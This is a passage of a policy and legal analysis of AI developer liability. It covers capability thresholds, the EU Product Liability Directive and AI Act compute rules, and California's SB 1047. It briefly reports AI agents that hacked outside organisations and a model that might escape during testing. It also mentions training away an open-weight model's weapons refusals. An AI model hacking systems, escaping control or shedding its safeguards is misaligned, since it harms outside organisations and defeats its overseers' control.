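The most obvious reason is that advanced systems can do more damage. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Conn observes that a badly swung hammer hurts whoever is holding the nail, a car accident can hurt passers-by and the people in both cars, and a plane crash can kill hundreds. Hand's formula also calls for more precaution when the potential damage is greater. Suppose outside testing costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 2% to 1%. If the failure would cost $500 million, the testing saves $5 million on average, so the developer should pay for it. If the failure would cost only $5 million, the testing saves $50,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

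This reasoning becomes unreliable when the harm is enormous and the probability tiny. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world, with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. If it would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 deaths. By this reasoning, a developer would have to spend as much to prevent it as to save 80 people from certain death, even though nobody can check the probability. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that effort should go where it is most useful, which may mean a smaller risk that people know how to reduce. The size of the possible harm is a good reason to take more care with advanced systems, but it does not determine how much more.

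Outsiders may also be less able to protect themselves from advanced systems. Tay's readers could see that its posts were vile and stop reading. Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI ethics and was not invited to Asilomar, argues in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. He refused to sign the principles because they do not require builders to disclose what such systems are for and how they work. But his example counts against reserving this duty for advanced AI. He cites the scandal in which Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating in secret software. The public couldn't see what that software was doing, even though it was hardly advanced AI.

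Builders' knowledge is another possible ground for their responsibility. Weld thinks that researchers should speak up about the risks because they understand the technology better than most people do. Lin quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that scientists have a "special responsibility" because new technology rests on their ideas. But these arguments apply to anyone with technical expertise. The ACM, a professional body for computer scientists, appeals to its members' understanding of computing systems in a code of ethics for the whole profession. Builders of advanced AI may know less about how their product will behave than a programmer writing payroll software. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the capabilities of the most advanced models are "not fully understood".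 Builders differ from other experts in that they can test a model before anyone else has it and can decide not to release it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, noted that the builders of the most advanced models are mostly well-resourced technology companies. But wealth is a reason to expect more of a company whatever it builds, so it supports a revenue threshold better than a capability threshold.

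Small developers, however, would carry a heavier burden. As Lin says, anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer, whether at Google or at home. The $1 million test would end a student's project but barely affect Google. Since most such projects could do little harm, the public would lose them and gain almost no safety. This is a strong argument against imposing expensive duties on everyone, but it does not excuse the student from simple ones, such as filtering out a list of words.

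Finally, developers need a rule they can apply. The twenty-first Asilomar principle, on risks, calls for precautions "commensurate with their expected impact", and Lin complains that this could refer to the probability of harm, the amount of damage or some combination of the two. A developer and a critic who interpret it differently may never agree on whether the developer did enough. A clear threshold gives a yes or no answer, ideally before training begins. The ninth principle's threshold is too vague for this, because any builder can decide that its own system is not advanced. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter was more definite. It called for a pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time, though someone still had to decide what counts as more powerful. Training compute is easier to measure, but it tracks capability imperfectly.

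### Knight Capital and AlphaGo

All of this assumes that more capable systems are more dangerous. Weld disputed that in his interview, while discussing the principle on risks rather than the one on responsibility. He argued that the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on its constraints and its effectors, which are whatever it can use to act on the world. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could not hurt anyone. Knight Capital's automated trading system was much less intelligent and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

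The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later put the loss at more than $460 million. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had left an old, defective function in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. In the summer of 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly, and on 1 August this triggered the old function, which could not recognise when it had filled an order. The program sent out more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Before trading opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight did not act on them.

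Knight lost its own money, so this is an imperfect example of harm to other people, although the SEC found that it had also put the markets at risk. The rule Knight broke is more instructive, because it tied a special duty to stock market access, regardless of how capable the software was. Since 2010, the SEC had required brokers with market access to control the risks of that access, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for failing to do so.

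The ACM's code of ethics uses similar triggers. It calls for "special care" with systems that become part of society's infrastructure. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, it also advises that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. The second rule would cover a program like Tay, which would fall below any plausible capability threshold.

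Weld's contrast is less decisive for today's general-purpose models. AlphaGo's skill was useless outside a board game, so it was easy to be sure it was harmless. The developer of a general-purpose model often does not know what customers will connect it to, so the model's abilities are the best early evidence of what it could do once connected. Capable systems are also harder to constrain. Greene points out that a manager who tells an employee to solve a problem does not need to add that he mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money, but someone has to think of such limits for a flexible machine. A law that considered only a system's capability, or only what it is connected to, would therefore miss some dangerous systems.

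### Degrees, excuses and a moving frontier

A threshold also makes responsibility all or nothing, although responsibility comes in degrees. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who attended the conference, told Gizmodo that attention to AI's promise and dangers should grow with its abilities. If one company's model falls just below the threshold and a rival's falls just above it, the two are almost equally dangerous, yet only the rival has to pay for months of testing. The first company may even have kept its model below the threshold on purpose to avoid that expense.

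People who build systems below the threshold may also conclude that they have no responsibility. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the principles, worried that armies would begin by fielding "stupid AI" in weapons that cannot tell combatants from civilians. A rule that applied only to advanced systems would let the makers of those weapons say that safety was somebody else's problem, which is the attitude Greene wanted the ninth principle to rule out.

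What counts as advanced also keeps changing. When Gizmodo reported on the principles, its example of the latest progress was a program that had beaten the world's best poker players. Six years later the Future of Life Institute used GPT-4 as its benchmark, which developers have long since surpassed. The governments at Bletchley defined the frontier as AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", without naming any.

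If "today" means November 2023, more developers cross the line every year, and eventually hobbyists will too. If it means the day someone reads the declaration, a model drops out of the category when its rivals overtake it, even though it can do as much harm as it could at release. The better reading depends on why we want a line. If we want one because of the harm a system could do, it should stay fixed until society is better defended. If we want one because builders know things outsiders don't, it makes more sense for the line to move, since outsiders gradually learn how older models behave.

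### An added duty and an exclusive one

Someone who favours a threshold can answer many of these objections by explaining what it is for. It might mark the point where responsibility begins, so that developers below it have none. Or everyone might owe a general duty of care, with extra duties for developers above the threshold. Similarly, drivers of heavy lorries have to pass a further test, but car drivers must still drive carefully.

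The governments at Bletchley affirmed that safety matters throughout the life of an AI system. They clearly intended an added duty for developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems, who they said have a "particularly strong responsibility" that includes safety testing. The G7 countries took the same approach in the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which build on the OECD principles for AI in general.

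The Asilomar list also makes more sense on this reading. Its fifth principle is that all teams developing AI should avoid cutting corners on safety, and its sixth is that all AI systems should be safe. The ninth gives a broader responsibility specifically to the builders of advanced systems. The drafters did not say this explicitly, but otherwise they would have wanted every system to be safe while thinking that most builders had no responsibility for making it safe.

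In the case of the workshop fire, a small developer below the threshold would still have to add a step, costing $5,000, in which a person approves flammable purchases, but it would not have to commission $1 million of outside testing. A developer above the threshold would have to do both. The neighbour could sue either developer for negligence.

This largely answers the worry that a capability threshold excuses developers below it, provided that the general duty is enforceable. The people Tay insulted would probably have had no claim in negligence. For harms like theirs, if developers above the threshold had legal duties and those below it were subject only to declarations, only those above it would be held responsible in practice. Lin warned of trouble ahead if norms and principles are "our primary line of defense".

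The objection about degrees also loses most of its force, because a general duty of care already rises smoothly with the probability and size of the harm. Two developers on either side of the line therefore owe almost the same care. Only the list of specific tasks, such as outside tests and reports, changes abruptly. Some companies will still stop just short of the line to avoid these tasks, but a law with several smaller steps would give them less reason to.

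Weld's objection counts against using capability as the only trigger for special duties, but it does not weaken the case for the duties themselves. Knight's program would have fallen below any capability threshold, yet it needed specific safeguards that such duties can require, including checks on new code and a limit on the firm's total exposure. A second trigger, for systems with access to markets, weapons or infrastructure, would cover such cases.

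The moving frontier also remains a problem. Treating the duty as an added one does not settle where to put the threshold or when to move it, so some institution has to keep revising it. Gizmodo noted in 2017 that the Asilomar principles had no provision for updates, and the list still does not define "advanced".

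## The European Union's two rules

European Union law comes close to combining a general rule for every developer with added duties for developers of powerful systems. The Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm from defective products, including AI of any capability. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to identify and reduce dangers, but it does not provide compensation for victims.

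### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*), and member states must write it into their national law. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

European law, unlike American law, is now clear that software is a product, whether customers run it on their own machines or use it over the internet, and that an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. The definition does not depend on training compute, tested ability or revenue, so it covers a chatbot as weak as Tay as well as the most capable model on sale. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a hobbyist's free program into a product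 it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the program's defects.

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. The neighbour could claim for her house, but the furniture workshop could not claim for its ruined stock, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. It also does not cover financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. It does cover medically recognised damage to mental health, so a chatbot could in principle cause compensable harm with words alone, though few of the people Tay insulted would have had such a claim.

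In some respects, the directive favours victims more than American law does. The neighbour would have a product claim even if the developer had used its purchasing agent only to stock its own offices, because a company that makes a product for its own use and puts it into service commercially is also a manufacturer. The developer can't limit her claim by contract, and no member state may cap it. If an arsonist had exploited a defect in the agent, the developer would still owe her the full sum, because another person's misconduct doesn't reduce her claim. If the defect lay in a model bought from another company, she could claim the full sum from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

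### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer's diligence is not a defence. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the other products people are likely to connect to it and the needs of its users. An agent that orders twelve drums of varnish remover for a business with nowhere to store them would probably fail this test.

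Although the directive does not require fault, foreseeability still matters because it helps determine how much safety the public may expect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as that caused by a lapse of concentration or by the way children behave, but a bizarre use would count for little.

The European Parliament and Council say that warnings are not enough to make an unsafe product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". Sparrow thought that programmers might pass the risk of an unreliable weapon on to an army by warning it. A European developer cannot shift the risk to its customers by warning them, let alone to a neighbour who never saw the warning.

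Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but don't create rules. One states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Matthias argued that the manufacturer of such a machine often lacks the control that responsibility requires. The directive instead makes the manufacturer answer for selling a machine that would change in ways the manufacturer could not predict.

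A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect comes from software it still controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can update it at any time. If learning changes the system so much that it counts as a substantially modified product, the law treats it as newly placed on the market at that point, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

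Matthias's lift manufacturer could therefore be liable if its program learned to close the doors on people, as long as the manufacturer could still update the program. The executive stranded on the 34th floor would get no compensation, because missing a meeting cost him only money.

### Proving it

The neighbour has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She has no access to the developer's test results or the agent's logs, and might not understand them if she did.

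The directive makes it easier for her to prove her case. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present that evidence in a form she can understand. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if such defects typically cause fires.

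Even with all this, the technology may be too complex for her to prove her case. She then need only show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is *likely*, and the court must presume it. The European Parliament and Council had AI in mind when they adopted this rule. She does not have to explain how the system works, or even which of its features make it hard to explain.

The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. The neighbour must still supply some evidence, and might need an expert to testify, for example, that rival agents ask for a person's approval before buying flammable goods. National courts decide case by case whether her difficulties are excessive, so similar claims may succeed in one country and fail in another.

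### Defects nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a developer can avoid liability for a defective product by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so what the developer itself knew is irrelevant.

The defence has no counterpart to the burden of precautions (B) in Hand's formula. Suppose a $30 million test would have revealed a defect with an expected cost of $20,000 a year. A developer that skipped the test would not be negligent under the formula, but existing scientific knowledge was enough to discover the defect, so the developer seems to have no defence under the directive.

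Knowledge gained after a product's release may also count, because a recital refers to the knowledge available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its agent therefore has to keep up with the science after release, whereas the maker of a hammer loses control when the hammer leaves the factory.

For AI, much depends on how a court describes the defect. Suppose one rare sequence of orders makes the purchasing agent ignore storage limits, and no existing method could have revealed this. The developer will say that the defect was undiscoverable. The neighbour will reply that the defect was the agent's tendency to do unpredictable things with dangerous goods, which everyone in the trade knew about. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about negligence for much the same reason. The directive doesn't say how specific the description of a defect must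 be.

The neighbour has the better argument. A developer that knows it can't rule out such failures has already discovered that the agent is unsafe without supervision. If courts accepted the developer's narrow description, the defence would cover almost any surprising output, and the recital about unexpected behaviour would have little effect. But her argument has a limit. If an occasional unexplained error made a product defective, every AI system would be defective, and the public is probably not entitled to expect software that never fails.

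Member states can remove the defence. They may keep existing laws that exclude it, as long as they notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it by a public interest such as safety or health, and go no further than necessary. It must then wait up to six months in case the Commission gives a non-binding opinion.

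A country could therefore exclude the defence for agents that buy goods. It could perhaps exclude it only for models above a certain capability, which would add a capability threshold to a law that has none. Every developer would still pay for harm from discoverable defects, but only developers of models above the threshold would pay for harm from undiscoverable ones. Their liability would still be less strict than that of a company that blasts with dynamite, because the victim would have to prove a defect.

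### The liability laws that Europe did not pass

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, its main provisions would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts ask AI companies for evidence, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The directive would have made carelessness easier to prove, but careful developers would still not have been liable.

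The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects had already looked doubtful. The Commission formally withdrew it that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

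The withdrawal matters most for harm that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, because that directive has similar rules on evidence. The workshop with ruined stock and a job applicant rejected by biased software have to rely mainly on national law, without the Commission's proposed help in proving their claims.

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal but included a promise to reconsider it within five years. That promise was dropped along with the rest of the proposal. Member states can still adopt their own strict liability rules if they base them on something other than a product defect.

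### The line at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act, published in July 2024, mainly aims to prevent harm. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The rules for systems depend mostly on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists banned practices such as social scoring, and "high-risk" uses such as safety components in transport and software that sorts job applications. These rules fit Weld's point that a system's danger depends on what it can act upon.

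The developer of a general-purpose model has duties even if it doesn't know how customers will use the model. (The Act's term is "provider", which roughly means a developer that puts a model on the European market.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication. A model trained with ten times as much compute only to play chess is not general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

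Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act's current wording. This threshold is a tenth of the one usual in American statutes.

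The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but prefers it for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Companies have to reserve computing power before a large training run, so they usually know whether they'll exceed the threshold before there is a model to test.

### Estimating training compute

For many large language models, a simple rule of thumb gives the total:

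training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold. The company can check this figure by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Five thousand chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half speed for 42 days, also come to about 9 × 10^24.

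The company then improves the model with synthetic data. It uses a model of the same size to generate 6 trillion tokens and trains on the best trillion. Generating a token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so generating all 6 trillion adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the best trillion adds 0.6 × 10^24. The total is now 1.08 × 10^25, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate the discarded text, because the company had to generate all of it to select the best.

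Other work doesn't count toward the threshold, including safety tests, failed experiments, publicly available practice material, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs the company uses to teach a smaller one. Excluding safety tests makes sense, since a developer might otherwise skip them to stay under the threshold. Excluding parent models is harder to defend, because a small model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to create.

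The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 11.7 × 10^24. This hardly matters for a model far from the threshold, but near it, two similar developers could reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the guidelines.

### Getting out of the class, or into it

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and lacks the capabilities the law presumes. The company must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and the added duties apply while the Commission considers it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

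The developer of the invented model would have a fair chance. The European Commission treats the capabilities of "the most advanced models" as changing over time, and it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The leading models of 2026 almost certainly took many times 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the invented model scores well below them, its developer can say that it isn't among the most advanced.

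A developer can't get an exemption from the added duties by arguing that good safeguards have made its model safe. The Commission accepts safeguards only as a way of fulfilling those duties. This seems right, since an exempt developer could later weaken its safeguards without having to keep assessing the risk.

The Commission can also apply the added duties to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, which include the number of parameters, the data, the compute, tested abilities and the number of users. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.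 This power allows the Act to cover models that perform well with little compute, but only if the Commission becomes aware of them.

The European Commission can change the figure of 10^25 itself. The Act's *Recital 111* calls it an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted as technology progresses and supplemented with tests of capability. Progress could justify moving it either way. Better training methods let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. They also make the most advanced models more capable, which is a reason to raise it if the law is meant to cover only those models. The Act's definition favours raising it, so a model can drop out of the class without becoming any less dangerous, as it can under the Bletchley definition.

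### Duties above the line

The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties begin with the main training run and last as long as the model does. They also apply to models released free under an open-source licence, whose developers are otherwise exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

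The Act limits which consequences count as systemic risks. They must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. For harm to health, safety, rights or society, the effects must be actual or "reasonably foreseeable". The European Commission includes loss of control over a model among these risks. A developer that takes this possibility seriously has to plan for behaviour it did not intend and can't describe in detail, much as Miller and colleagues wanted Microsoft to do. But the law does not require it to find a danger that no reasonable assessment could reveal.

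Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by other adequate means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer following the code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people concerned enough money, staff, information and computing power. Greene complained that engineers and managers each leave safety to someone else, but a company that follows the code has to decide in advance who is responsible for it.

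### Companies that modify a model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further for a particular purpose. Under the guidelines, a company counts as the developer of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified model is also classed as posing systemic risk, and its new developer takes on the added duties.

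For the invented model, a third is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 6 trillion tokens. A firm that turns the model into a purchasing agent might train it on 50 million tokens of order records. That takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/120,000 of that amount. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its reason for the rule is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk.

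Even a small modification can be dangerous. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter, may need very little compute to train away its refusal to help with weapons. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that person as a developer, but a company relying on the figure would not expect to be treated as one.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law provides another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or alters the danger. The directive sets no numerical threshold, and an evening's training could be enough.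 The firm selling the purchasing agent may therefore have no duties as a model developer under the AI Act and still owe the neighbour $2 million.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

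The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their added duties. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, because most of the duties are written for models already on the market.

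The Commission has limited means to check what companies tell it. Shortly before its powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Developers calculate their own compute and decide whether they have crossed the threshold. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' declarations. Without that capacity, a developer could understate its compute and avoid the added duties until someone noticed how capable its model was.

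Official guidance is also provisional. The guidelines bind the Commission's enforcement in practice, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. This matters to developers because the law presumes that a model complies if it meets such standards, but not if its developer only follows the code of practice.

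In 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. It also banned, from December 2026, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems without easing them. As of 27 July 2026, the official text of Article 51 showed no amendment to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

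The delay leaves a gap in prevention, because the rules that depend on a model's capability are in force but most of those that depend on dangerous uses are not. The Act's special duties for a modest system that controls a safety component in a railway may not apply until 2027 or later, although the maker can already be liable if the system is defective and injures someone.

### The powder and the oil in Europe

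Suppose the purchasing agent is on sale in Europe under the new directive when the powder and oil ignite and burn down the neighbour's house.

The neighbour would first have to prove that the agent was defective. She could argue that the public expects software not to behave hazardously. But the agent bought two products sold as harmless, as a careful human buyer might have done, and the public can hardly expect it to know more chemistry than chemists do. The powder and the oil are more likely to be defective. Even if a court found the agent defective, its developer would owe nothing if it could prove that nobody could have discovered the danger. The makers of the powder and the oil could try the same defence. The neighbour would get her $2 million from the developer only if the court found a defect and her country had removed the defence for products of this kind. The model's capability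 would matter only if the country had made it a condition of removing the defence.

Under the AI Act, the added duties apply only to sufficiently capable models. They would not apply if the agent ran on a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, unless the Commission had designated that model. They would apply to the invented model, trained with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer has probably not breached them. The developer had to assess risks that were reasonably foreseeable and could spread widely, and this fire met neither condition. Any fine would go to public funds and would not compensate the neighbour for the lost house.

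The model's developer might nevertheless have to report the fire. The European Commission treats an incident as serious if a model directly or indirectly causes certain harms, including serious damage to property, though the developer could argue that a purchase that went exactly as intended is not an incident caused by the model. A report could help later victims, though not this neighbour. Once chemists understand the reaction, a company that can still update its agent can no longer say that the danger is undiscoverable. If it lets the agent keep buying the powder and the oil together, the next person whose house burns down as a result will have a much stronger claim.

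## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed its veto

The European Union put its liability rule and its capability threshold in separate laws. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have combined the two by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that keep the bill's compute threshold, but they mostly require developers to publish their plans and report what goes wrong.

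### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that much computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

The second condition, a training cost above $100 million, matters more as computing gets cheaper. The chips in the European example each perform about 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour at half speed. If renting one costs $2 an hour, training with 10^26 FLOP takes 56 million chip-hours and costs $112 million, so the bill would have covered any model trained with more compute than that. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, a developer can use almost 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP before its costs pass $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every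 year, but the cost threshold could have changed only with inflation, so the agency could never have brought a model below that cost under the law.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to Europe's guideline of one third. The firm that turned a model into a purchasing agent by training it on order records used 3 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the Californian threshold.

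When someone else modified a model more lightly, the bill still required the original developer to take reasonable care that the modified copy did not cause a catastrophe. The drafting is muddled on this point. Read literally, the definition of a fine-tuned copy excludes fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, but the developer also had to explain how its tests dealt with all later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

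### Reasonable care against critical harm

The bill defined "critical harm", its term for a catastrophe, by cause as well as size. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The definition included other grave harms of comparable severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

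Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance. This went further than American product liability, which does not apply to purely internal use. The bill also required yearly independent audits from 2026, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

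Under the bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies that had built comparably powerful models. This would have supplied some of the baseline that Haykel found missing from negligence law. But if every leading company tests too little, each looks reasonable beside the others, so the bill sensibly made the comparison relevant but not conclusive.

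The duty did not extend to unforeseeable harm. Even if the powder and the oil had burned down a port instead of a house, the purchasing agent's developer would not have breached the duty, because reasonable care could not have revealed the danger.

Only California's attorney general could sue a developer for breaching these safety duties. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later breaches. For the $112 million model, those maximums would be $11.2 million and $33.6 million. The harm did not have to be catastrophic. The attorney general could also seek damages, punitive damages and a court order. The neighbour could not have sued under the bill, but it would not have affected her ordinary negligence claim.

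### The dispute over the bill

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A company can drop a voluntary commitment when a rival is about to overtake it, which is when the public most needs the company to honor that commitment.

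According to the law firm Linklaters, OpenAI said the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California". The threat to leave was not very convincing, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company had its offices, so a company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would have gained little.

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, also opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The bill would have applied to World Labs only if it spent more than 40% of that on a single training run. Start-ups had more reason to worry that large companies, fearing penalties, would stop publishing the model parameters that small companies used as a free starting point for their own products.

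Developers of open-weight models objected that they would be responsible for what others did with their models. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall them or stop anyone from training away the safeguards. The bill partly allowed for this by applying the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled. The duty of reasonable care was harder to satisfy, because a developer that knew how easily others could remove its safeguards might have had to conclude that publishing the model was itself unreasonable.

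Supporters of the bill could accept that result for a model that would help someone kill thousands of people. The developer of a model that could not do so would have had to do some testing and could then have published it. So the dispute about open models depends mostly on whether developers can tell these two kinds of model apart before release. If tests are unreliable, cautious companies will withhold some harmless models and careless companies will publish some dangerous ones.

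### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to selecting models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used for critical decisions.

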